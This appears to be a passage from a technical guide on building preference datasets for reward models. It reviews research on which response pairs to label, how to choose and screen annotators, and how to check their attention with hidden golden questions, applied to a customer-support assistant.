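Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that a dataset usually records one verdict per pair. If 60% of annotators would prefer reply A, a single vote for A enters the loss as though everyone did. Writing $p$ for the share who would prefer the better reply and $\bar p$ for its average, they find that the resulting error in the loss is proportional to

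$$\operatorname{Var}(p) + (1-\bar p)^2.$$

This is small when annotators agree strongly on the average pair and the strength of agreement varies little between pairs. Collecting more votes is an impractical way to fix the problem on close pairs, because estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes up to 97 judgments per pair. The derivation treats $p$ and the reward model's score gap as unrelated, which can't be right for a trained model, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

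Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on roughly 120,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons, measured the gap between its scores for the two replies in each pair, and retrained on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then trained policies against the new reward models, and GPT-4 compared the policies' replies with the preferred replies in the test data. For Llama-2 7B, the win rate rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the 60% of pairs that had the widest gaps. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 64% to 75% with the widest half. Random subsets did much less well. Keeping even fewer of the widest-gap pairs generally hurt, and training on the narrowest gaps produced reward models with accuracy below 50%. Training on the widest gaps barely changed the reward models' ordinary test accuracy, so a team that checked only accuracy would have missed the benefit.

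Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The change in a reply's probability during DPO implies a reward for that reply. From each dataset, they kept the tenth of pairs whose two replies had the closest implied rewards. Reward models trained on these pairs scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on the RewardBench test than those trained on a random tenth. The smallest subset had about 6,100 pairs, close to the support team's scale.

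Qi and colleagues argue that the loss has larger gradients on close pairs, and that a label is most informative when either reply is equally likely to be chosen. But an annotator's random choice between two equally good replies is just as unpredictable, and the model can't learn anything from it. Machine-made labels are probably more consistent than people's on close pairs, and three of their four datasets used them, which may explain part of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues. On the one dataset with human labels, the gain over random selection was 1.7 points. Qi and colleagues also ranked pairs by a signed gap that depends on the existing label, so a team can't use their rule to decide what to label.

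Best-of-N pairs are one way to build wide gaps before labelling. The team samples N replies, finds the best and pairs it with a random other one or with the worst. The 2,048 pairs that taught a reward model as much as 8,192 ordinary ones were of this kind, with N at 16. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* explains it through the gap that the reward model ends up learning, whose main term is

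$$N \log \frac{F(y)}{F(y')},$$

where $F$ is the share of ordinary replies that a given reply equals or beats. For one reply at the 90th percentile and another at the 50th, this comes to 1.2 when N is 2 and 9.4 when N is 16. A wider gap survives more estimation error. The price is that nearly every comparison involves an outstanding reply, so the reward model sees few contests between middling ones. In synthetic data, ordinary pairs caught up at about 8,000 comparisons and were far ahead at 131,000. With real prompts they caught up but did not overtake.

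The method saves human labour only if an existing reward model does the shortlisting and a person then judges the single resulting pair. In the experiment, a reward model picked the best of the 16 replies, so this step needed no human judgments. The paper suggests that annotators could find the best reply with a knockout tournament of $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but $\log_2 N$ is the number of rounds. Sixteen replies need 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require about 30,700 judgments, far more than the 8,192 they replace.

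### What easy pairs fail to teach

Zhang and colleagues give the best reason to distrust a dataset made only of comparisons between replies of very different quality. A policy that maximizes score minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the top tenth of replies gets 63% of the new policy's probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%. This is fairly light optimization, with a KL divergence of 1.3, about the same as best-of-9. Even so, mistakes in scoring the very good replies affect what customers receive far more than mistakes in scoring the bad ones.

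In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of replies correctly came close to ideal performance at moderate KL divergence, while one that reversed the top replies led to collapse. Their experiments are consistent with this, though they used written grading criteria instead of comparisons. Criteria refined on pairs of replies from a strong model produced better policies than criteria refined on pairs from a weaker one.

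A support assistant that already avoids rude and useless replies gains little from a thousand more labels marking such replies as worse. It gains more from labels that show which of two sensible diagnoses is right. Annotators are least reliable on these pairs, so it seems best to start with pairs that differ clearly in quality and label pairs of similarly strong replies later, with more than one judgment on each.

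### Letting the reward model choose

Active learning hands part of this choice to the model in training. The best-known recent result is from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, played the annotator. It turned its two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and drew a choice at random from that. Each cycle of the algorithm works as follows:

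1. The current policy writes 16 replies to each of 64 prompts.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all sharing one backbone, predicts the winner of every possible pair. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The simulated annotator chooses between the two replies.
4. The reward model and the ensemble learn from the 64 choices.
5. The policy learns from the updated reward model, both on these prompts and on 64 new ones that need no labels.

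The ensemble helps distinguish pairs that are uncertain because there is too little data from pairs whose replies are about equally good. Each network starts from a different random function, so the networks agree where past labels have determined the answer and differ elsewhere. If all 100 predict a 50% chance that the first reply is better, the replies are probably equally good and a label would be wasted. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but one label will show that many of them are wrong. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive" against "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" against "Neutral".

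Step 5 adds a small positive constant, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, to the policy's training signal for every reply. Without the constant, the signal is the predicted chance that the reply beats its rival, minus one half, so a reply with a 62% chance gets +0.12 and its rival gets −0.12. With this signal alone, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding the constant prevented the collapse. A constant of 0.05, for example, changes the pair to +0.17 and −0.07. This probably helps because lowering the probability of a bad reply moves that probability to all other replies, including nonsense, whereas raising the probability of a decent reply moves it to a known reply.

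With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000 labels on replies from the original policy. The much-quoted 1,000-fold reduction in labels, from a billion to a million, is an extrapolation. The researchers extended fitted curves for both methods far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

Even the tenfold figure reflects fresh replies and constant updates as well as clever selection. Versions with those features and random pairs already did much better than the conventional pipeline. The experiments used a single simulated annotator, so they didn't test the effects of fatigue or disagreement between annotators, and Asghari and colleagues left multi-turn conversations and the choice of prompts to future work. Running the loop with people is possible but awkward. The team's 4,500 training judgments make about 70 batches of 64. At five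 minutes a judgment, ten agents would need about half an hour per batch, and would then have to wait for the next update.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, isolated the effect of choosing which two replies to label. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote replies, an ensemble estimated each reply's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and one of several rules picked two replies for a language-model judge. The researchers then trained a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on the data from each rule. The table shows improvements over the starting model, in points, on RewardBench 2 for reward models and on the average of four tests for policies. The researchers treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise.

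| How the rule picks the pair | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Large Qwen model over small one, no judging (DeltaQwen) | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 33.9 | 12.0 |

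Pairs of replies with a wide gap in quality again give the best results. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that aim for such pairs without requiring every reply to be judged, do well in both columns. Random choice also produces good reward models, and choosing purely by uncertainty, the rule closest to DeepMind's, is not clearly better. DeltaQwen uses the fewest resources and trains the best policy, but its reward model is by far the worst. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the replies always come from the same two models. A reward model can probably do well on such data just by recognizing the larger model's style.

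The claim of equal or better results from a sixth of the labels applies to the policies. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match those trained on the full conventional dataset. Active selection may therefore save little labeling for a team with 4,500 labels.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that their selection rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random choice. They repeatedly labelled fresh replies from policies of up to 7 billion parameters and trained the policies with DPO. The rule favoured prompts on which the policy was unsure and pairs of replies with a large implied reward gap, and it took about 20 times as long per cycle as random choice. It did protect one fragile policy, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities collapsed in some runs with random pairs. They tested only one rule and did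 not train a reward model on the labels they collected, so their result doesn't refute DeepMind's. It does suggest that fresh, varied replies provide much of the benefit without the extra time spent on selection.

### A selection plan for 6,000 judgments

Given this evidence, the support team should get the dialogues and replies right first and let active selection decide only part of the budget. One reasonable division is:

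| Use | Judgments | What annotators compare |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1,500 | Random pairs of the assistant's replies, three judgments each |
| Practice | 300 | A mixture of easy and hard pairs |
| Round 1 | 1,500 | Mostly wide gaps |
| Round 2 | 1,500 | Half uncertain pairs, half random |
| Round 3 | 1,000 | Close contests between strong replies |
| Whole conversations | 200 | The old assistant against the new one |

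The dialogues come from recent logs, with a cap on each topic and at most two turns from any conversation, plus a small share of cases written for the dataset. The test set needs randomly chosen pairs because a selection rule would fill it with unusual ones, and the measured accuracy would then depend on the rule as much as on the reward model.

In round 1, the current assistant drafts 16 replies per dialogue, and annotators compare the one a public reward model scores highest with another chosen at random. A quarter of the comparisons should instead use two random drafts. This keeps middling replies in the data and limits the influence of the public model, which may simply give long answers higher scores. Collecting only one judgment per comparison is least risky in this round, because the gaps in quality are wide.

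For round 2, the team trains its own reward model with a small ensemble on top. It chooses half the pairs where the ensemble disagrees most and the other half at random, in case disagreement is a poor guide to which pairs are worth labeling. In round 3, the team first optimizes the assistant lightly, then draws pairs from its highest-scoring replies. With three judgments per pair, this gives only about 333 comparisons, but they cover the kinds of replies the assistant will be most likely to produce after training.

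The 200 whole-conversation judgments are for checking the assistant, not for training the reward model. They can reveal faults that may be invisible in any single reply, such as the new assistant asking for the account number twice or repeating itself without making progress.

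## Choosing the annotators

Judging whether a reply to a router complaint names the right fault takes more expertise than judging whether it is rude. The support team could assign its 6,000 judgments to six senior agents whose job is to diagnose line faults, to newer agents, to outside annotators or to customers, and each group would make different mistakes.

Collecting more judgments reduces the effect of haphazard mistakes, such as those a tired annotator makes when skimming a reply. If each annotator independently has a 30% chance of picking the worse reply, a majority of three picks it 22% of the time. More judgments don't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Suppose one reply gives a confident but wrong diagnosis, the other contains a sensible question, and 70% of people who have never tested a line prefer the confident one. A majority of three then picks the worse reply 78%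 of the time, and thousands of such labels will train the reward model to favour confident wrong diagnoses.

Careful selection of annotators helps most with mistakes that many annotators share, because it changes what the annotators know. It can't settle matters of taste, such as whether a frustrated customer wants an apology before a question. Selecting for agreement on these matters fills the team with people who share the same taste.

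### Screening for agreement with the researchers

The best-documented screening test comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It tested candidates in four ways:

- They flagged sensitive text (anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings), and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
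- They ranked several replies to the same prompt, which the researchers had also ranked.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts that needed some nuance, and the researchers graded these from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to get a team with varied knowledge.

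The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written replies, though the researchers applied them loosely. Agreement of 75% is quite high. In the earlier summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, though on a different task. A candidate who meets the 75% cutoff probably shares some of the researchers' tastes as well as their care. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar practice in which researchers select "super raters", often for their high agreement with the researchers.

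The published results show little clear benefit from the screening. The screened annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time. The two groups may have judged different items, so this doesn't show that screening did harm. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, but the two models differed so much that this is a coarse test.

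Ouyang and colleagues also split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training, so swapping individuals within the team made little difference. However, all the annotators followed instructions from the same researchers and asked about hard cases in the same chat room.

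Screening also uses up a small team's judgments. Suppose each candidate judges 20 comparisons and must match the senior agents on at least 15 to pass. A candidate with a true agreement rate of 80% passes about 80% of the time, but one with a true rate of 65% still passes about 25% of the time. Testing 15 candidates uses all 300 judgments that the support team set aside for practice. A test of 50 comparisons with a pass mark of 38 cuts the weaker candidate's chance of passing to about 7%, but uses 750 judgments. A manager who has read these agents' work for years may learn less from the test than an outside company would.

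### Screening by how people write

Anthropic vetted its annotators lightly for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies. They invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of the workers' dialogues, kept the people whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, and added others from Upwork after similar vetting. This gave them a regular group of around 30.

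Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did not filter annotators by agreement, and when they checked afterwards, annotators and researchers agreed on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. They suspect that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had also told its annotators to rely largely on their own idea of helpfulness, which leaves more room to disagree. For both reasons, the gap between 63% and OpenAI's 75% cutoff doesn't measure the effect of screening.

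One attempt to have annotators review one another's choices failed because people who raised difficult topics had a harder choice between replies, and so got lower agreement scores. These scores are not very useful for choosing between candidates unless they all judge the same comparisons.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. One would expect this if many of the annotators' mistakes were haphazard and training averaged them out. However, that model was trained on about 140,000 comparisons, and a model trained on 4,500 has far fewer to average over.

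Annotators also shared some mistakes, and often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. In its three most confident errors on a separate test, the reward model scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of those misleading answers, about US presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written it by hand, so the model may also have failed because the text was unlike anything in its training data.

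### When annotators can't tell two models apart

Askell and colleagues had already run into the limits of this kind of workforce in 2021, while collecting roughly 6,000 comparisons to rank their own models. Annotators preferred the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. These two models also did about equally well against the smaller ones. For example, each beat the 3-billion model 66% of the time.

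Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two models were equally capable. They blamed the annotators' training and incentives, since the annotators had only simple instructions and an implicit reason to finish quickly. This is plausible, but nobody checked it by giving the same conversations to better-trained annotators. The requests may instead have been too easy to need the larger model.

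If their reading is right, the problem gets worse as assistants improve. Annotators with little technical knowledge are most likely to be guessing in the support team's third round of labelling, which compares pairs of strong replies.

### Thousands of annotators with entry requirements

NVIDIA hired annotators for their subject knowledge on a large scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the replies. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from the first reply being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a short reason. They could search the web but not use a language model.

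For each part of the data, the table shows the entry requirement, the agreement between annotators, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on that part alone. Weighted κ measures agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are outside tests that mostly require choosing a correct reply over a flawed one. All the reward models use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 backbone.

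| Training data | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Weighted κ | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Standard | 0.896 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | Relevant degree | 0.894 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | Software engineering work | 0.897 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| The three English parts | 32,413 | As above | – | 79.9% | 73.7% |
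| HelpSteer2 (earlier dataset) | 9,125 | – | 0.878 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

The agreement figures are high partly because Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest judgments of each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those were far apart. The specialists, who had to meet stricter entry requirements, agreed with each other no more than the general group did, but their material may have been harder.

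A reward model trained on fewer than 5,000 comparisons judged by people with science degrees was about as accurate as one trained on nearly 19,000 general comparisons. The best scores beat the previous records of 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench by wide margins, but much of the gain came from the backbone and training method. With those held fixed, training on the new data instead of HelpSteer2 raised scores by about 5 points on each test.

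Hiring programmers did not produce a reward model that was good at judging code. The model trained only on their labels scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code questions, while the model trained on the science labels scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the programmers were instructed to weigh comments and coding style, whereas the benchmark measures only whether code is correct.

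Scale AI's annotators, who judged the English parts, mostly called one reply clearly better. Annotators from the translation company Translated, who judged the multilingual part, more often gave hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firm verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older collection. The code prompts came from the same collection, yet Scale AI's annotators gave firm verdicts on them too, which somewhat supports the first explanation. A team that buys labels from two vendors could easily mistake a difference in annotators' habits for a difference between the replies.

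The reward models' own habits differed as well. When both replies were short, the English model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the flawed reply was longer. The multilingual model fell only from 85% to 78%. Even so, the English model trained the better policy:

| Llama 3.3 70B policy | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
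| Before training | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| With the multilingual reward model | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| With an earlier NVIDIA reward model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| With the English reward model | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |

Language models grade these three tests, and they may share the English reward model's bias toward long answers. The ranking is still a reason not to choose annotators by the reward model's benchmark score, since the reward model that scored highest on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three new policies.

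None of this shows how much the specialists' knowledge contributed, because the parts of the dataset differ in their prompts, topics and instructions as well as their annotators, and Wang and colleagues never gave the same comparisons to people without the qualifications. Their case for specialists rests partly on the fact that the leading AI companies were still hiring human experts in 2025 despite having the strongest models.

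### Giving the same comparisons to experts and others

To check whether specialists' labels produce a better reward model, researchers can have specialists and non-specialists label the same comparisons, train one model on each set of labels, and test both models on cases with known answers. Little evidence of this kind has been published, so a team has to find out for itself whether its experts are worth the money.

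*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a procedure for a project that can afford only one expert. The expert, non-experts and a language model all label the same subset of the items. The procedure then scores how closely the model and each non-expert match the expert on each item. If the model matches more closely than the non-experts do, it is the better choice for labeling the remaining items.

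The support team can compare its own staff in the same way. One senior agent and two newer agents each judge the same 100 comparisons, half about diagnosis and half about tone. These 300 judgments can double as the practice round. If the newer agents match the senior one on 42 of the 50 tone comparisons but only 30 of the 50 diagnosis comparisons, the team knows it needs experts for diagnosis. With 50 comparisons of each kind, only a gap of perhaps 15 points or more will stand out from chance. The comparison also assumes the senior agent is correct, so any odd preferences that agent has become part of the standard.

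Expert annotators can be very expensive. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, paid its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, 6,000 five-minute judgments cost $125,000. Annotators at $25 an hour would supply 60,000 judgments for the same money. But at the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries, ten times as many labels would add less than 4 points of accuracy, and collecting more labels doesn't correct a mistake that most of the cheaper annotators share.

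### Whose preferences the model learns

On matters of taste, a few excellent annotators may agree with each other but not with the people who will use the assistant.

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its annotators, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of the customers who supplied the prompts, and they don't claim that these are the right people. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, about 90% had a degree and none was over 64. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. In Anthropic's regular group, by contrast, about two thirds of the 28 who answered were white. None was 55 or older.

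More labels from the same people don't fix an unrepresentative group. Suppose $J$ annotators, drawn at random from the customers, supply equal shares of $n$ labels. The variance of the estimated average preference is roughly

$$\frac{s_{\text{people}}^2}{J} + \frac{s_{\text{labels}}^2}{n},$$

where $s_{\text{people}}^2$ measures how much people differ from one another and $s_{\text{labels}}^2$ how much one person's judgments vary. Only the second term shrinks when each annotator works longer. If 60% of customers firmly prefer brief replies and 40% prefer chatty ones, ten annotators give an estimate with a standard error of 15 percentage points, even if they supply 100,000 labels. With five annotators, there is a 32% chance that most of them hold the minority view. With 25 the chance is 15%, and with 101 it is 2%.

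Recruiting annotators from many countries does not guarantee variety. HelpSteer3-Preference used annotators from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who worked on its general part were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Much of the international variety was in the programming and multilingual parts.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found it unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially on subjective matters. Hannah Rose Kirk then led the PRISM project, which in 2024 published 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. PRISM links each person's ratings to their profile, so researchers can see how the results change with the people they sample. In its case studies, the ranking of the models depended on which people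 the researchers sampled. PRISM sought out controversial and value-laden subjects, so people probably disagree less about routine subjects such as broadband faults.

A 2025 successor from Meta, the Community Alignment dataset, has almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. The accompanying study surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. This limits what a broad sample of annotators can achieve, because a customer who wants a blunt two-line answer cannot express that preference if both drafts are long, cautious and cheerful. The researchers therefore prompted the model for replies that differ in their values. The support team could similarly ask for one brief draft and one chatty draft in some of its comparisons.

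### A few experts or a broad sample

A small group of experts makes most sense when replies can contain errors that most people would miss. A small group is also easier to communicate with, which is why Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small. A broad sample makes more sense when the people affected want different things and none of them is mistaken. Bai and colleagues also hoped that labels from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset, but they had enough labels to dilute many random mistakes.

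Customers are the obvious broad sample for a support line, and unlike the agents, they know whether the advice worked. But nobody can screen them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users replies from two different models and estimating each user's attentiveness from their choices. If one model is clearly better, someone who picks its replies only half the time is probably not reading them. This wouldn't work with two replies from the same model, since even an attentive user should pick each about half the time. The method needs several choices per person, and it could misclassify people with unusual tastes as careless.

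Most support replies involve both knowledge and taste, so the team can divide the work between senior and newer agents. Senior agents could take the 1,000 close comparisons between strong replies, plus the half of the test set that depends on diagnosis. That is 1,750 judgments, or about 24 hours for each of six agents. Newer agents could handle most of the first round, where the replies differ widely in quality, and split the second round with the senior agents by topic.

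Customers are the best people to make the 200 judgments on whole conversations. If 200 customers each judge one pair, their answers would estimate the share who prefer the new assistant to within about 7 percentage points. Having ten customers judge 20 pairs each would cost the same but could give a much less reliable estimate. The sample should include customers who gave up on the chat, because those who stayed to the end and agreed to help are probably the easiest to please.

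## Training annotators and checking their work

Two senior agents can agree on what is wrong with a customer's line and still label the same comparison differently. One may prefer a curt reply with the right diagnosis, and the other a courteous reply that reaches the same diagnosis one message later. The support team has to decide which reply annotators should prefer, write that decision down, teach it to a dozen annotators, and check that they still apply it on their five-hundredth comparison.

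### Guidelines, a course and a pilot

Incomplete instructions can spoil a dataset even when annotators follow them. In its 2019 work on summaries, OpenAI asked annotators only to make sure the summaries were accurate. Sentences copied from the source are accurate, so annotators preferred them, and the model learned to copy.

In the next summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues judged many comparisons themselves before writing any instructions. They then had a few annotators do the same, discussed the disagreements, and drafted guidelines for a larger group. They listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style, and acknowledged that no fixed rule could settle trade-offs between them. A separate rating task had firmer rules. A summary containing any claim absent from the source, however small, could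 score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. The researchers ran a small pilot of that task to find remaining points of confusion before bringing in everyone else.

The support team needs similar rulings on whether a correct diagnosis beats a polite reply that asks one more question, and whether a reply automatically loses if it repeats a step the customer has already tried. If all the agents judge the same 25 comparisons as a pilot, their disagreements should reveal many of the cases that the guidelines missed.

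*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes fairly thorough training for the annotators of the original HelpSteer dataset. NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, engaged about 200 annotators in the United States and gave them written criteria for every level of every rating, with worked examples. Candidates first took assignments that tested their English, then a course that ended with a test on 35 sample replies. Such a test can show whether someone has understood the guidelines, but not how carefully they will read weeks later. At least two people later reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA ran its own checks before releasing 37,120 rated replies.

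### Staying in contact

Stiennon and colleagues put more of their effort into what happened after hiring. During paid training, annotators saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. Those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement stayed on. In the main task, they first wrote down how they understood each summary without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. A support agent could similarly write down the likely fault before opening either reply.

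Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show annotators where they differed from others. Annotators discussed hard cases in a chat room, during office hours and on occasional video calls. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) adds that the company removed the most obvious reason to rush by paying its roughly 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged.

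On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the annotators were more consistent than the researchers. The project also had no group of annotators without the close contact, so nobody knows how much the contact helped. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion probably brought out details that one person had missed, though some people may have just given in.

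Annotators' standards can also drift over months. To make drift detectable, most batches included comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the human-written summaries. Because these sources were fixed, a change in how often annotators preferred the early model's summaries would have indicated a change in the annotators. The rate stayed roughly constant.

### Hidden questions and the attention model

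Feedback helps people who misunderstand the task, but a manager also needs to know who has stopped reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe this with a single number, η. An annotator attends to each comparison with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If an attentive annotator answers correctly with probability $a$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \eta a + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac12 + \eta\left(a - \frac12\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \frac12}{a - \frac12}.$$

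An annotator who is 95% accurate when attentive has an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%, if η = 0.8, and 72.5% if η = 0.5.

To measure annotators' accuracy, the team must mix comparisons whose answers it already knows with ordinary ones. Survey researchers call these known-answer comparisons golden questions. The table shows how often a test that requires annotators to get at least 80% of the golden questions right would give the wrong result for each annotator.

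| Hidden questions | Annotator with η = 0.8 fails | Annotator with η = 0.5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 32% |
| 60 | 7% | 12% |
| 100 | 4% | 6% |

Separating these two annotators with roughly 90% reliability takes about 60 hidden questions, and 95% takes about 100. Giving 60 to each agent on a team of twelve uses 720 judgments, or 12% of the budget. The 500 test comparisons, each with three judgments, provide a rougher check without requiring extra judgments. An agent who judges 125 of them and agrees with colleagues only half the time is probably guessing, but 125 ordinary comparisons are too few to separate η = 0.8 from η = 0.5 reliably.

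The hidden questions have to be unambiguous. If only 60% of attentive annotators would give the expected answer, the two annotators' accuracies are 58% and 55%, and telling them apart with 90% reliability takes about 1,800 questions. Having an expert re-judge ordinary comparisons is slow for the same reason. On three datasets with many close pairs, *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of each annotator's judgments. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each reply.

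Hidden questions must also look ordinary, because an annotator who recognizes them may read those carefully and skim the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, suggest using an existing reward model to choose them from the data. An expert then checks the candidates, which are the comparisons whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, a public reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about.

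Both requirements are hard to meet in the support team's third round, because every comparison is between two strong replies and an obviously bad reply would stand out. A better hidden question for this round has two polished diagnoses, one of which contradicts a test result the customer reported three messages earlier, so annotators have to read the conversation to answer correctly.

### Testing hidden questions on real annotators

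Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each person judged which reply was safer in nine pairs, and their answers to two of the pairs determined a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, those two pairs included a line identifying them as attention checks and stating which reply to pick. The other 45 saw the same pairs without the line.

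Among people who saw the disguised version, those who got both pairs right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With the labelled version, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated careful from careless annotators by 11 points instead of 7. A wider gap was expected, but with so few people and only seven ordinary pairs each, the 4-point difference could easily be chance. The ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't test how well hidden questions predict accuracy on close pairs.

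Both papers also analyse how to tie pay to the results. An employer who can't observe effort directly does worse than one who can, but this loss shrinks as the number of hidden questions, $n$, grows. If passing earns a fixed bonus, a calculating annotator will do just enough work to pass, and the loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. If pay instead rises with every correct answer, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which *How Humans Help LLMs* proves is the best possible rate. These results assume that annotators weigh only effort against money, which is a poor description of salaried support agents.

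A cheaper check is to show annotators some comparisons twice. This needs no expert and works on matters of taste, because it compares annotators only with themselves. For the same reason, it can't catch someone who always picks the longer reply. *How Humans Help LLMs* puts the chance of giving the same answer both times at $\frac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the chance that the annotator is paying attention and $\delta/2$ is the chance that an attentive annotator changes their mind. The formula assumes that an annotator is either attentive both times or inattentive both times. If attention lapses separately each time, $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$, and an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ appears to have $\eta = 0.64$.

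### How NVIDIA raised agreement in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 shows how much work can remain after guidelines and screening. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took both largely from the original HelpSteer. Yet in the initial collection, annotators agreed poorly, with a weighted κ of only 0.465 for helpfulness. NVIDIA and Scale AI made several changes to the original process, some from the start and some along the way:

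- At least three annotators rated each reply, where HelpSteer had used one. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points on the scale from 0 to 4, two more people rated it. The average was 3.41, which implies that about a fifth of replies went to five people.
- Each annotator rated both replies to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better reply would get a clearly higher rating.
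- The companies settled edge cases in the guidelines, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.
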